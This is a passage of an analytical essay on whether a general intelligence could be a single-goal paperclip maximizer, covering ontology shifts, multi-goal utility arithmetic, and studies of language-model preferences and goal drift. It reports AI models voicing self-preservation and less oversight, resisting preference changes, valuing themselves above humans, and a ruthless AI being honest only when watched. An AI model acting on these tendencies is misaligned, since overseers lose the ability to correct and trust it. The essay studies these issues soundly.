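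If Taylor is right, strong orthogonality is false, because some combinations of intelligence and goal need extra machinery. That would make a very intelligent paperclip maximizer more awkward to build, but not contradictory. She says that even the weaker claim, that such an agent could exist, is in doubt if some values are incompatible with a realistic ontology. Some may be. *Which values are stable under ontology* gives the example of a person who values faith in God and then stops believing that God exists. Paperclips are a poor candidate, though, because learning that they consist of particles is no reason to think they don't exist.

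Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, but adds that it's unclear what question she is answering. Her arguments don't support any figure.

### Goals that shift through learning

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish two ways that ordinary learning can change what an agent pursues. In motivation drift, the agent's preference changes, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent keeps its goal but interprets it differently. For example, a person who wants to protect pets might decide that cows are pets and start protecting cows too.

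Designers who prevent one kind of drift tend to make the other worse. They can stop motivation drift by fixing the goal in the machine's program, but then they have to define the goal by hand, before they know which concepts the machine will learn. Or they can let the machine acquire new goals by association, as people do. Herd and colleagues discuss a Christian who loses their faith but goes on helping the poor, because this had gone along with serving God for so long that it had become rewarding in itself. The same flexibility also leads people to take up stamp collecting and drugs.

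A maximizer that learned by association might come to value full warehouses and well-oiled machines for their own sake. If learning physics then undermined its concept of a paperclip, it would still value those things. This is the most likely way for a maximizer to develop the more varied values that critics expect of a general mind. But the new values would come from making paperclips, and they would include human welfare only if looking after people had regularly led to paperclips. A maximizer also need not be designed to learn this way. Herd and colleagues worry that a machine with a fixed goal would misinterpret it catastrophically, but they don't argue that such a machine is impossible.

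### Translating before the shift

A maximizer has a reason to preserve its goal, so one that expects its concepts to change has a reason to work out beforehand which arrangements of particles are paperclips. If it waits until it has discarded the old concept, it may have no standard left for choosing how to express its goal in the new ones.

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, suggests that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that instead. Its example is a person who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Concluding that the universe contains no real warmth would be like deciding that you aren't wearing socks because there are only threads. The article offers the rule as advice to confused humans and acknowledges that someone who stopped valuing warmth altogether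 would be equally consistent. The maximizer has a stronger reason to follow the rule, since it can foresee how many paperclips it would lose by giving up on them.

The machine may not need to discard its old concepts. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial about a machine that wants to make diamonds, says that a realistic agent would probably use maps of the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designed an aeroplane and about atoms when it did chemistry. A maximizer could likewise go on counting clips on tables and use particle physics only to predict what will happen to them. But the tutorial says that nobody had yet worked out a formal theory of such maps. It also says that trouble would probably begin long before any new physics, as soon as the machine found a more efficient way to store what it knows. This is a problem for the reply, because a young maximizer may not be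 clever enough to foresee the change or prepare for it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have since proved when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden concepts. We can treat the maximizer before and after its shift as the two agents. Suppose it looks at two large boxes of paperclips from a factory machine with an unknown length setting. The setting meets two conditions, at least approximately:

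- Either box alone is enough to work out the setting.
- Once the setting is known, one box gives no further information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call a concept that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their examples include the temperature of a gas, which anyone can measure from any reasonably large portion of it. They prove that if the second agent's concepts fully explain why the two boxes resemble each other, those concepts contain enough information to recover the first agent's concept. Roughly, both boxes carry the information about length, so anything that fully explains their resemblance must include it. They also prove that a concept that fails the first condition has no such guarantee, because another agent could explain the resemblance without using that concept.

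This is much better than an ad hoc rule for corridors, and the theorem still holds with small errors. But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem shows only that the information is somewhere in the new model. The maximizer still has to find that information and connect its utility function to it.

### Several translations that fit equally well

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that theories with very different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. Similarly, two translations may agree about every paperclip the machine has seen but disagree about the next one.

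In *Ontology identification*, the diamond machine defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It then learns that atoms have nuclei, and that a carbon-14 atom has two more neutrons than the most common kind of carbon atom. The old goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because it didn't distinguish between atoms with different numbers of neutrons. The tutorial compares this to someone who has always sorted everything into people and non-people, and then meets a chimpanzee.

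A maximizer looks for whatever counts as a paperclip and takes the fewest resources to make, so it will spend most of its time on cases like these. The Earth's iron would make a million times as many paperclips if each weighed a millionth of a gram instead of one gram. Suppose the machine is certain that the large ones count but gives only a 1% probability to a translation on which the tiny ones count too. The expected number of paperclips is still ten thousand times higher with the tiny ones, so a machine that maximizes the expected number will make those, even though they are too small to hold paper. A more cautious machine might make only things that count as paperclips on every plausible translation, and would fill the world with ordinary steel clips. The original goal doesn't settle which of these rules to use, either.

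In both cases the machine ends up with a narrow goal. De Blanc's formula can't produce a broader one, because it only averages values that the agent already had. If the old utility function gave no weight to human life, no choice of *φ* will add any. A bad translation is therefore more likely to replace paperclips with something equally pointless than with a broad set of concerns.

A change in its picture of the world could also leave the machine with no usable goal. Suppose its utility function returns zero for any world without basic, indivisible paperclips. Once it accepts particle physics, nearly every outcome it considers likely has a utility of zero. The tutorial predicts that such a machine would act entirely on the remaining possibility that the old ontology was right, even if it put the chance at one in a billion, and that its behavior would be hard to predict. Critics could fairly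 say that this machine had stopped being a paperclip maximizer in any useful sense. But to show that a paperclip maximizer is inconsistent, they would have to show that every general intelligence must fail to translate its goal into the new ontology, and a machine that keeps counting clips on tables seems to avoid that failure.

The essay *no strong orthogonality from selection pressure* argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open will tend to win. If goals converge on anything, it predicts, they will converge on "neither human morality nor paperclips, but intelligence optimization itself". This argument is about which agents survive competition, so it doesn't rule out a maximizer without rivals. A mind that cared only about its own intelligence would also be as single-minded as one that cared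 only about paperclips.

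## A machine that wants paperclips and staples

Some critics would object to any single-minded machine, whether it wanted paperclips or more intelligence. They expect a complex mind to have complex motives, so they think a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would care about many things, with paperclips at most one of them. Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference. He thinks a machine that wanted paperclips, staples and ninety-eight other such objects would be as bad for people as one that wanted only paperclips. Simple arithmetic suggests that he is right about the harm to people, but that the number of goals would make a difference to the paperclips.

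### Complex minds and complex motives

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued for the critics' view in "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk as an account of how an irrational belief had won over so many brilliant people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, paraphrased and answered 22 of Cegłowski's arguments in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). One of them, in MIRI's paraphrase, is that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent.

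MIRI accepts that high intelligence probably requires a complex understanding of the world, but sees no reason why the goals should be complex too. Its example is a corporation that tries to maximize its net present value, which is roughly what all its future profits are worth today. That goal is easy to state, but pursuing it takes factories, lawyers and five-year plans. The example is a little weak because the people who make the plans have motives of their own, and we don't know how well a company would do without those motives. It still shows that a simple goal can require a very complicated organisation.

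Another of Cegłowski's arguments supports the opposite conclusion. He describes a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft. He uses this example to argue that a superintelligence might also be unambitious. But if the roommate is a fair example, great intelligence can also go with fairly simple tastes.

In an older exchange on LessWrong, a researcher who posts as davidad rejected the idea that anyone could attach a paperclip goal to a superintelligence. He thought someone might give the machine a compulsion to make paperclips, but that it would postpone acting on it while it developed mining, manufacturing and space travel. It would never turn everything it had into paperclips, because then it could never make any more. Or it might rewrite itself to remove the compulsion.

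A patient maximizer would behave much as davidad describes, except for the rewriting. Suppose a machine starts with one unit of equipment and has ten years. Each year it can either make one paperclip per unit of equipment or double the equipment. If it makes paperclips every year, it ends up with 10. If it doubles its equipment for nine years and makes paperclips only in the tenth, it ends up with 512. In the eighth year it would be busy with mines and rockets and would not yet have made any paperclips. If the doubling could go on forever, the machine would have no best time to stop, which is a puzzle for whoever writes its utility function. But a machine with a finite amount of matter would eventually have none left to expand into.

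davidad also argued that a clever maximizer would want to build modified versions of itself, to see whether they found better ways of making paperclips, but couldn't trust them. They might lose interest in paperclips and hide the fact. If it played safe and built none, a group of faster-changing machines could defeat it. This is a good reason to doubt that maximizers would win a long competition, although a maximizer with no rivals could afford to be careful.

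Another participant replied that human intelligence works well for goals evolution never prepared it for, such as playing chess and sending people to the moon. Someone asked whether these were final goals or only means to something else. The participant conceded that humans are the only general problem-solvers we can study, and that their final goals are notoriously hard to identify. So the moon landing shows that a general mind can work towards almost any goal, but not that it could have almost any final goal.

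One reader took davidad to mean that a general mind must also care about things like planning and the future. The result might be a thriving civilisation of machines that worshipped paperclips and used them as money. The reply was that a maximizer would care about planning and the future too, but only because they lead to more paperclips. We could tell the two apart when there were too many paperclips, because the civilisation would stop making them to prevent inflation and a maximizer would carry on.

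### Values that tell a mind what is relevant

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) explains why the minds we know best have so many values. Living things have to keep feeding and repairing themselves or they die. An animal killed by a poisonous berry can't learn to avoid it, so evolution gave animals a sense of taste that makes them spit out bitter berries before the poison can kill them. Heylighen thinks human values grew out of mechanisms like this one. He says language models have no drives of their own because they have no bodies to maintain. But they absorb human values along with knowledge from their training text, and he concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

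He also argues that any intelligence separated from such values would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possibilities matter to a decision. He imagines a shopper who compares products by 24 criteria, such as price, safety and beauty. Even if each criterion had only a yes-or-no answer, there would be almost 17 million combinations, and real criteria are vaguer and affect one another. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function.

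This argument combines two difficulties, scoring outcomes and predicting them. The shopper finds it hard to score the products because she cares about so many things. A paperclip maximizer would find scoring much easier, apart from awkward cases such as half-bent wires. Predicting an action's results is hard whatever the goal, but people manage by considering only a few options, and Yudkowsky's definition lets a maximizer do the same.

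The maximizer would still need quick ways to decide what was worth evaluating. It might learn to treat rust, power cuts and the price of steel as cues to what affects paperclip production, much as bitterness is a cue to poison. An observer could easily mistake its attention to these cues for a rich set of values.

Heylighen's argument is stronger as a claim about how minds come to exist. The animal dislikes bitter berries without wanting descendants, and evolution didn't have to give it any larger aim. If training could give machines only likes and dislikes, and never the aim these serve, nobody could train a paperclip maximizer, but that wouldn't make the maximizer inconsistent.

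### The word "monomaniacal"

Dario Amodei makes a more limited objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is arguing against people who believe that training will inevitably produce AIs that seek power. He says they assume, without admitting it, that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complex psychologically. They pick up a huge range of humanlike motivations from the text they first learn from, and later training seems to select among these more than it adds a new goal.

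This claim is about the models that companies build now, and researchers can test it by checking whether a model pursues its goals coherently. Amodei doesn't say that a machine with one goal is impossible, and he still thinks complex machines can be dangerous. He expects models to develop many strange behaviours, some persistent and destructive. A model might decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players.

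Yudkowsky had already objected to the word "monomaniacal" in a post that was circulating by March 2025. MIRI quoted the post against Amodei in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeats the quotation in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and calls Amodei's description a strawman.

In the post, Yudkowsky says that writers gave the machine one goal to make the explanation easier, so they could talk about the expected number of paperclips instead of a formula with a hundred terms. But "the number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything", because the results would be the same. What matters is that none of those things is a universe full of living beings who enjoy themselves and care about one another.

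He adds that people are monomaniacal in the same sense. Imagine a creature that cares only about sorting specks of dust into heaps, each containing a prime number of specks. It would notice that we spend our lives on friends, food and music and never make a heap of seven, and it couldn't persuade us to start. We understand prime numbers, and we aren't making an effort to avoid thinking about dust. We just don't want heaps of dust, and having many other wants doesn't make us any more open to this one.

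### A thousand units of matter

Whether a machine with both goals gets "the same results" as a machine with one depends on how its utility function combines the two goals. Suppose a machine has 1,000 units of matter and can turn each unit into one paperclip or one staple. Let *p* be the number of paperclips and *s* the number of staples.

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, such as

*U* = 2*p* + 3*s*

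A thousand paperclips would be worth 2,000, an even split 2,500, and a thousand staples 3,000. The machine therefore makes only staples, even though it also wants paperclips. Yudkowsky's post has a third term, worth 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock. If a clock used 500 units of matter, the machine could make two, worth 2,000, so it would still make only staples. If a clock used 200 units, it could make five, worth 5,000, so it would make only clocks. A machine that maximizes a sum like this puts all its matter into whatever gives the most value per unit, however many goals it has.

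Many people would find such a machine odd because they get less out of each extra helping of something they already have. A logarithm behaves like this:

*U* = log *p* + log *s*

When the machine already has *p* paperclips and *s* staples, one more paperclip adds about 1/*p* to its utility, and one more staple adds about 1/*s*. It gains more from whichever it has fewer of, so it ends up with 500 of each. If the logarithms for paperclips and staples had weights of 2 and 3, it would make 400 paperclips and 600 staples rather than only staples.

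Yudkowsky mentions a further possibility, in which the value of each thing approaches a ceiling, but at different rates. For example,

*U* = (1 − e^(−*p*)) + (1 − 1/(1 + *s*))

Each part approaches 1 but never reaches it. The paperclip part rises much faster. Ten paperclips bring it above 0.9999, while ten staples bring the staple part only to about 0.91. So the machine makes a few paperclips first, and once another would add almost nothing, it uses nearly all the remaining matter for staples. The best division is 14 paperclips and 986 staples.

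In this last case, the more matter the machine has, the more single-minded it looks. With a million units, it would make 28 paperclips and 999,972 staples. The logarithmic machine would divide its matter equally, however much it had. So a machine with a hundred goals may act as if it had only one, but it doesn't have to. Mowshowitz claims that for a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing" as one narrow goal. This is true in the sense that a single formula can rank all possible outcomes, but a machine that follows a single formula may still make many things.

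The formulas above settle every conflict between paperclips and staples, so the machine only has to do the arithmetic. Critics might hope that a second goal would give it something to reflect on, since Müller and Cannon observed that people think about their goals when the goals conflict. That could happen if the machine wanted both and had no rule for trading one against the other. It would have to find a rule, and so would be thinking about its final goals, as critics expect of a general mind. But working out how many staples a paperclip is worth wouldn't give it any reason to care about people.

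### Adding human welfare

Now let *h* be the number of units of matter that the machine devotes to human welfare. If welfare has a weight of zero, the machine gives it nothing under any of the three formulas. It might look after people for a while, but only as a means of getting stationery. Adding more kinds of stationery to the list doesn't help people, and in this sense Yudkowsky is right.

A small weight can make a difference. Suppose the logarithmic machine has

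*U* = log *p* + log *s* + 0.01 log *h*

The machine divides its matter in proportion to the weights, so welfare gets 0.01/2.01 of the total, or about 0.5%. If it uses the weighted sum instead, people get nothing at a weight of 0.01.

| Utility function | Paperclips | Staples | Units for human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*p* + 3*s* | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| log *p* + log *s* | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| (1 − e^(−*p*)) + (1 − 1/(1 + *s*)) | 14 | 986 | 0 |
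| 2*p* + 3*s* + 0.01*h* | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| log *p* + log *s* + 0.01 log *h* | about 497.5 | about 497.5 | about 5 |

Half a percent might be plenty or far too little. If the machine had a galaxy to divide up, half a percent would be far more than people have now. But suppose people need 50 units to survive, and the logarithmic machine gains a fixed 0.01 of utility if they do. If it has 1,000 units, giving up 50 lowers its utility by about 0.1, so it lets people die. If it has a million, giving up 50 lowers its utility by only 0.0001, so it saves them. A machine that cared very slightly about people could therefore be most dangerous while it still had few resources.

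All this assumes that *h* measures something actually good for people. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of welfare might use its half percent to put people on dopamine drips.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect even a small weight. He thinks the chance that a hundred uncontrolled goals would include a good future is practically zero, just as it is for one goal. Whether the number of goals matters depends on the chance for each one. If the goals are independent, having a hundred of them raises a one-in-a-billion chance to about one in ten million, which is still practically zero, but raises a 1% chance to 63%.

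Language models don't get their goals at random, since they learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection with a comparison to monkeys at typewriters. Monkeys that typed letters in combinations common in English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys that typed at random, but they still wouldn't manage it. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a language model also learns from English text and can recite long stretches of *Hamlet*. Some ways of learning from people work far better than others. A model that can write movingly about kindness may still not be kind, but we have to find that out by studying how training shapes its goals rather than by counting possible goals.

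### Why Byrnes expects ruthless machines

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, accepts that today's language models are mostly not ruthless, but expects future superintelligence to be, unless someone invents a new technique to prevent it. He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a machine that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

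Byrnes starts from the fact that a machine that can found a successful company or invent a new science isn't choosing its actions at random. He thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it finds the rare actions that work.

One is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, in which the machine has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Planning programs and programs that learn by trial and error from rewards both work this way. Byrnes says such programs are ruthless by default because they look for any means that achieves the objective. An innocent objective such as "it's good if the human is happy" turns into making sure at all costs that the human is happy, perhaps by drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

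The other explanation is imitation. A machine can learn to predict what a skilled person would do and then do that. Byrnes believes that language models get nearly all their abilities this way. They are not ruthless because most of the people they imitate aren't.

Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to be enough for superintelligence. Since the Stone Age, people have invented farming, mathematics and computers without anyone to copy them from. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks that to make comparable progress, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on whether the ideas worked. Over the centuries, less and less of what they knew would come from people. So either language models will remain imitators and another kind of AI will overtake them, or someone will find a way to give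 them the full power of consequentialism. Byrnes expects the first, but he thinks the resulting AI would be ruthless either way.

Language models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder to believe that they can't get far beyond what people have taught them. That leaves Byrnes with the second possibility, and he would have to show that the training behind these results makes models ruthless as well as capable.

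### Objections to the argument

Several commenters pointed out that humans plan well enough to build civilisations and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees this is strong evidence that a solution exists. He thinks evolution made people kinder by giving them social instincts, and that programmers don't yet know how to do the same for a machine. He also accepts that the human solution might depend on growing up in a human body among other people, which would be very hard to copy.

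One commenter put the chance of getting "nice AIs" above 50%, provided that developers keep training a model's character while it goes on learning. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and a model might do the same. Byrnes doubts that its character would survive unlimited learning, since what it learned would always be judged by some measure of success. The commenter replied that character could be a permanent part of that measure. Their disagreement is mostly about a kind of training that nobody has tried, and neither had evidence about learning on that scale.

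Another objection is that ruthlessness may not be the best strategy. A man who only pretended to care about his friends would have to keep track of both his real motives and his pretended ones, and they would eventually find him out. If equally capable AIs judged one another's honesty during training, honest ones might do best there too. Byrnes answers that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works, including being honest whenever someone might be watching. He thinks people find lying tiring for emotional reasons, not because it is hard to keep track of two stories. This seems right for a machine much cleverer than its judges, but the objection was about judges as clever as the machine.

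The objection most relevant to the number of goals is that a planner maximizes its own internal evaluation of what it expects to happen, rather than anything in the world directly. That evaluation could respond to learned concepts such as loyalty, caution or keeping promises. The commenter who raised this objection also warned that a long search may find plans that score highly for loyalty without being loyal.

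Byrnes's argument doesn't require the machine to have only one goal. A machine could pursue a hundred goals ruthlessly, and he says he would be happy in principle for a ruthless consequentialist to rule the universe if its aim were a wonderful future for everyone. He thinks trying this would be extremely dangerous, partly because someone would first have to define that future without loopholes.

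## Language models that represent many goals

Language models are the most general AI systems built so far, and the leading ones can explain what a steel merchant, a nun or a paperclip maximizer would want. This makes them the closest existing systems to the mind that critics describe, which understands many goals besides its own. Researchers can also experiment on language models, whereas the paperclip maximizer is hypothetical.

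### How a model learns about goals

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text that people have written. When a thief in a crime novel hears footsteps in a museum, a model will predict the next page better if it represents that the thief wants a painting and the guard wants a quiet shift. Representing goals also helps it predict takeover bids, love letters and reports of chess matches. To predict all of these well, the model has to represent most of the goals that people write about. People have written a great deal about paperclip maximizers, so it also learns about the goal of maximizing paperclips.

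This training doesn't favour any of these goals over the others. The model gets as much credit for correctly predicting the thief's escape as for correctly predicting his arrest. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* describes the result as a simulator, which learns to imitate how a given text would continue. Like the chess coach, a model at this stage can plan for either side, but it has nothing like the coach's wish for the pupil to win.

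A goal that appears in a model's answers may belong to a character the model is portraying. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* reports that models often gave answers that expressed a desire to preserve themselves or have less human oversight. Larger models gave such answers more often, and training on human feedback made them more common. A commenter on the study saw no reason for alarm, arguing that any fairly large model can write a story about a dangerous robot. The commenter thought the "Assistant" character had become more agent-like, not the model simulating it.

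The commenter is right that such answers prove little by themselves. But if a company lets the Assistant run a bank account, the character's goals will affect where the money goes. A model that always acts as one character chooses its actions by that character's goals, which is what it means to hold a goal. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite evidence that such characters correspond to stable representations inside the models, so they are more than surface behavior.

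Later training affects which goals guide the model's behaviour. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train a model in a repeated game against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to exploit the opponent's trust. Afterwards it was also more selfish in other tests, including one in which a player decides how much to share with someone else. The model presumably represented both selfishness and generosity before and after the training, but the training changed which it acted on.

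### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had found millions of "features" inside the model, each of which becomes active when the model reads about or sees a particular thing. To make this version, they strengthened a feature that responded to mentions and pictures of the bridge.

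Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it would suit the bird's orange colour.

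Anthropic had changed the model's internal activity directly, without telling it to pretend anything or training it on extra text about bridges. The model still had concepts of a love story and of the kinds of names people give their pets. A general system can evidently focus heavily on one subject and keep many of its other abilities.

But being preoccupied with a subject is different from having a goal. Suppose a user offers to print ten thousand posters of the bridge if the model answers one question without mentioning it. A machine whose goal was to make the bridge more famous would leave it out of that answer. Golden Gate Claude would probably have mentioned it anyway, because the amplified feature pushed its answers towards the bridge regardless of the consequences.

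### Maximizers and pseudo-agents

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies arguments about AI risk, defines a utility maximizer as a system that always does whatever maximizes a particular utility function, given its beliefs. She uses "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards some outcome, but not consistently.

Grace uses the example of a thermostat. An ordinary one turns on the heating when a room is cold. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows. A system much further along the same scale upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She thinks people are not very far along this scale.

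She also describes "weak pseudo-agents", which are even less consistent than people but can still be useful. One could consist of a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, go north". With enough rules it might tidy a house every day, but it wouldn't look for new ways to keep houses tidy or try to make itself more consistent.

Grace says that, strictly speaking, every physical system that pursues goals is a pseudo-agent, because no real computer could work out the best action in every situation. This doesn't rule out the paperclip maximizer, which only has to judge all the actions it evaluates by the same standard and choose the best of them.

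An AI could therefore run a supermarket chain well without being a profit maximizer. Grace imagines systems that plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because their designers didn't build them to behave that way. To find out whether a language model is closer to the tidying machine or the mining empire, we need to know how consistent its preferences are and whether it acts on them.

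### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model to choose between many pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first.

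They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[ (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ]

Here Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming about 84%. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property rights have an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one list of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent in this sense.

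The larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles, but for the largest models fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

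The models were still unlike a paperclip maximizer. Their preferences covered pets, politics, money and much else. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of something, such as the number of lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the preferences very well. On such a curve, going from 10 to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A paperclip maximizer values its thousandth paperclip as much as its first, so its curve would be a straight line.

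Some of the preferences were ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable to outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed. This looks like a mild form of goal preservation, though Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

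### A better clinic

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they seem. They argue that it is fairly easy to find a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices, so a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. Suppose a model would rather give a village a clinic that opens once a week than give a city a museum. It should still choose the clinic if the clinic opens every day.

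They took 100 of the statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had each model choose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

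| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one. The test is harsh, since a single stray answer can fail a whole series by lowering a count from ten choices out of 20 to nine. Even so, a careful maximizer would easily prefer more of a good thing to less.

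This disagreement is unresolved. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between real tasks instead of imaginary outcomes, and again found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. It also cites other recent work that found only moderate coherence in such choices. Perhaps models have become better at ranking things they have heard of without becoming equally good at extending the ranking to slightly different things.

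### Offering a model something it prefers

A ranking of outcomes isn't a goal unless the model acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do this by offering them outcomes that matched their stated preferences. They first ranked outcomes for each of seven models, using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking.

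The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Three AI judges compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without being told which was which.

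A paperclip maximizer that believed such an offer would write its best essay for a million paperclips and make little effort for staples. The language models' essays showed no such difference. The judges preferred the entry written for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman simply stressed how important it was to perform well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case even a maximizer would have had no reason to try harder. But they wrote worse entries when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the offer.

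These results show that a model can rank outcomes very consistently when asked, even if the ranking has no effect on how well the model works. In Grace's terms, the models behave like utility maximizers when they fill in a questionnaire, but like much weaker pseudo-agents when they write an essay.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent can also lose a goal gradually. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway et al. (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to keep carbon emissions low. Every quarter the models bought and sold shares. They also received news stories and emails from colleagues that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

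The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that an agent invests according to its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when instructed to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when instructed to keep emissions low.

Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal", and that it should ignore emissions, greatly reduced the drift. Messages changed an agent's behaviour most when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. Developers had trained the models to value these things, so the models already had tendencies that competed with the goal in the instructions.

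In another version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means of lowering emissions, then switch back. This tests whether an instrumental goal can turn into a final one, as when a maximizer comes to value full warehouses for their own sake. Three of the models drifted substantially, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after pursuing profit for 64 quarters, although it sometimes failed to sell a few.

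To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier messages with random strings of characters. The more random text an agent had in its history, the worse it did afterwards, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do worst. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions, though Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive. The agents probably had not reflected on emissions and decided that profit mattered more.

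### Newer models on the same test

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these models hardly drifted in 30 quarters. But when some of them took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, they continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in all versions of the test.

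Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions halfway through, replacing profit with low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually went on pursuing profit. They could have been preserving their original goal or could have failed to notice the change, and the experiment couldn't show which. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had time to reason, it usually switched to low emissions, so inattention seems the more likely explanation.

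Current models can keep a goal through much longer tasks. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games, which took hours and about a thousand calls to the model. On the large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol stayed on its goal 100% of the time. It followed its original plan less closely towards the end, scoring 91.4% in the last quarter. Nearly all of its departures from the plan still served the goal, and they usually involved additions approved along the way. Müller and Cannon's general also departs from a plan to serve her goal when she gives up a battle to win a war.

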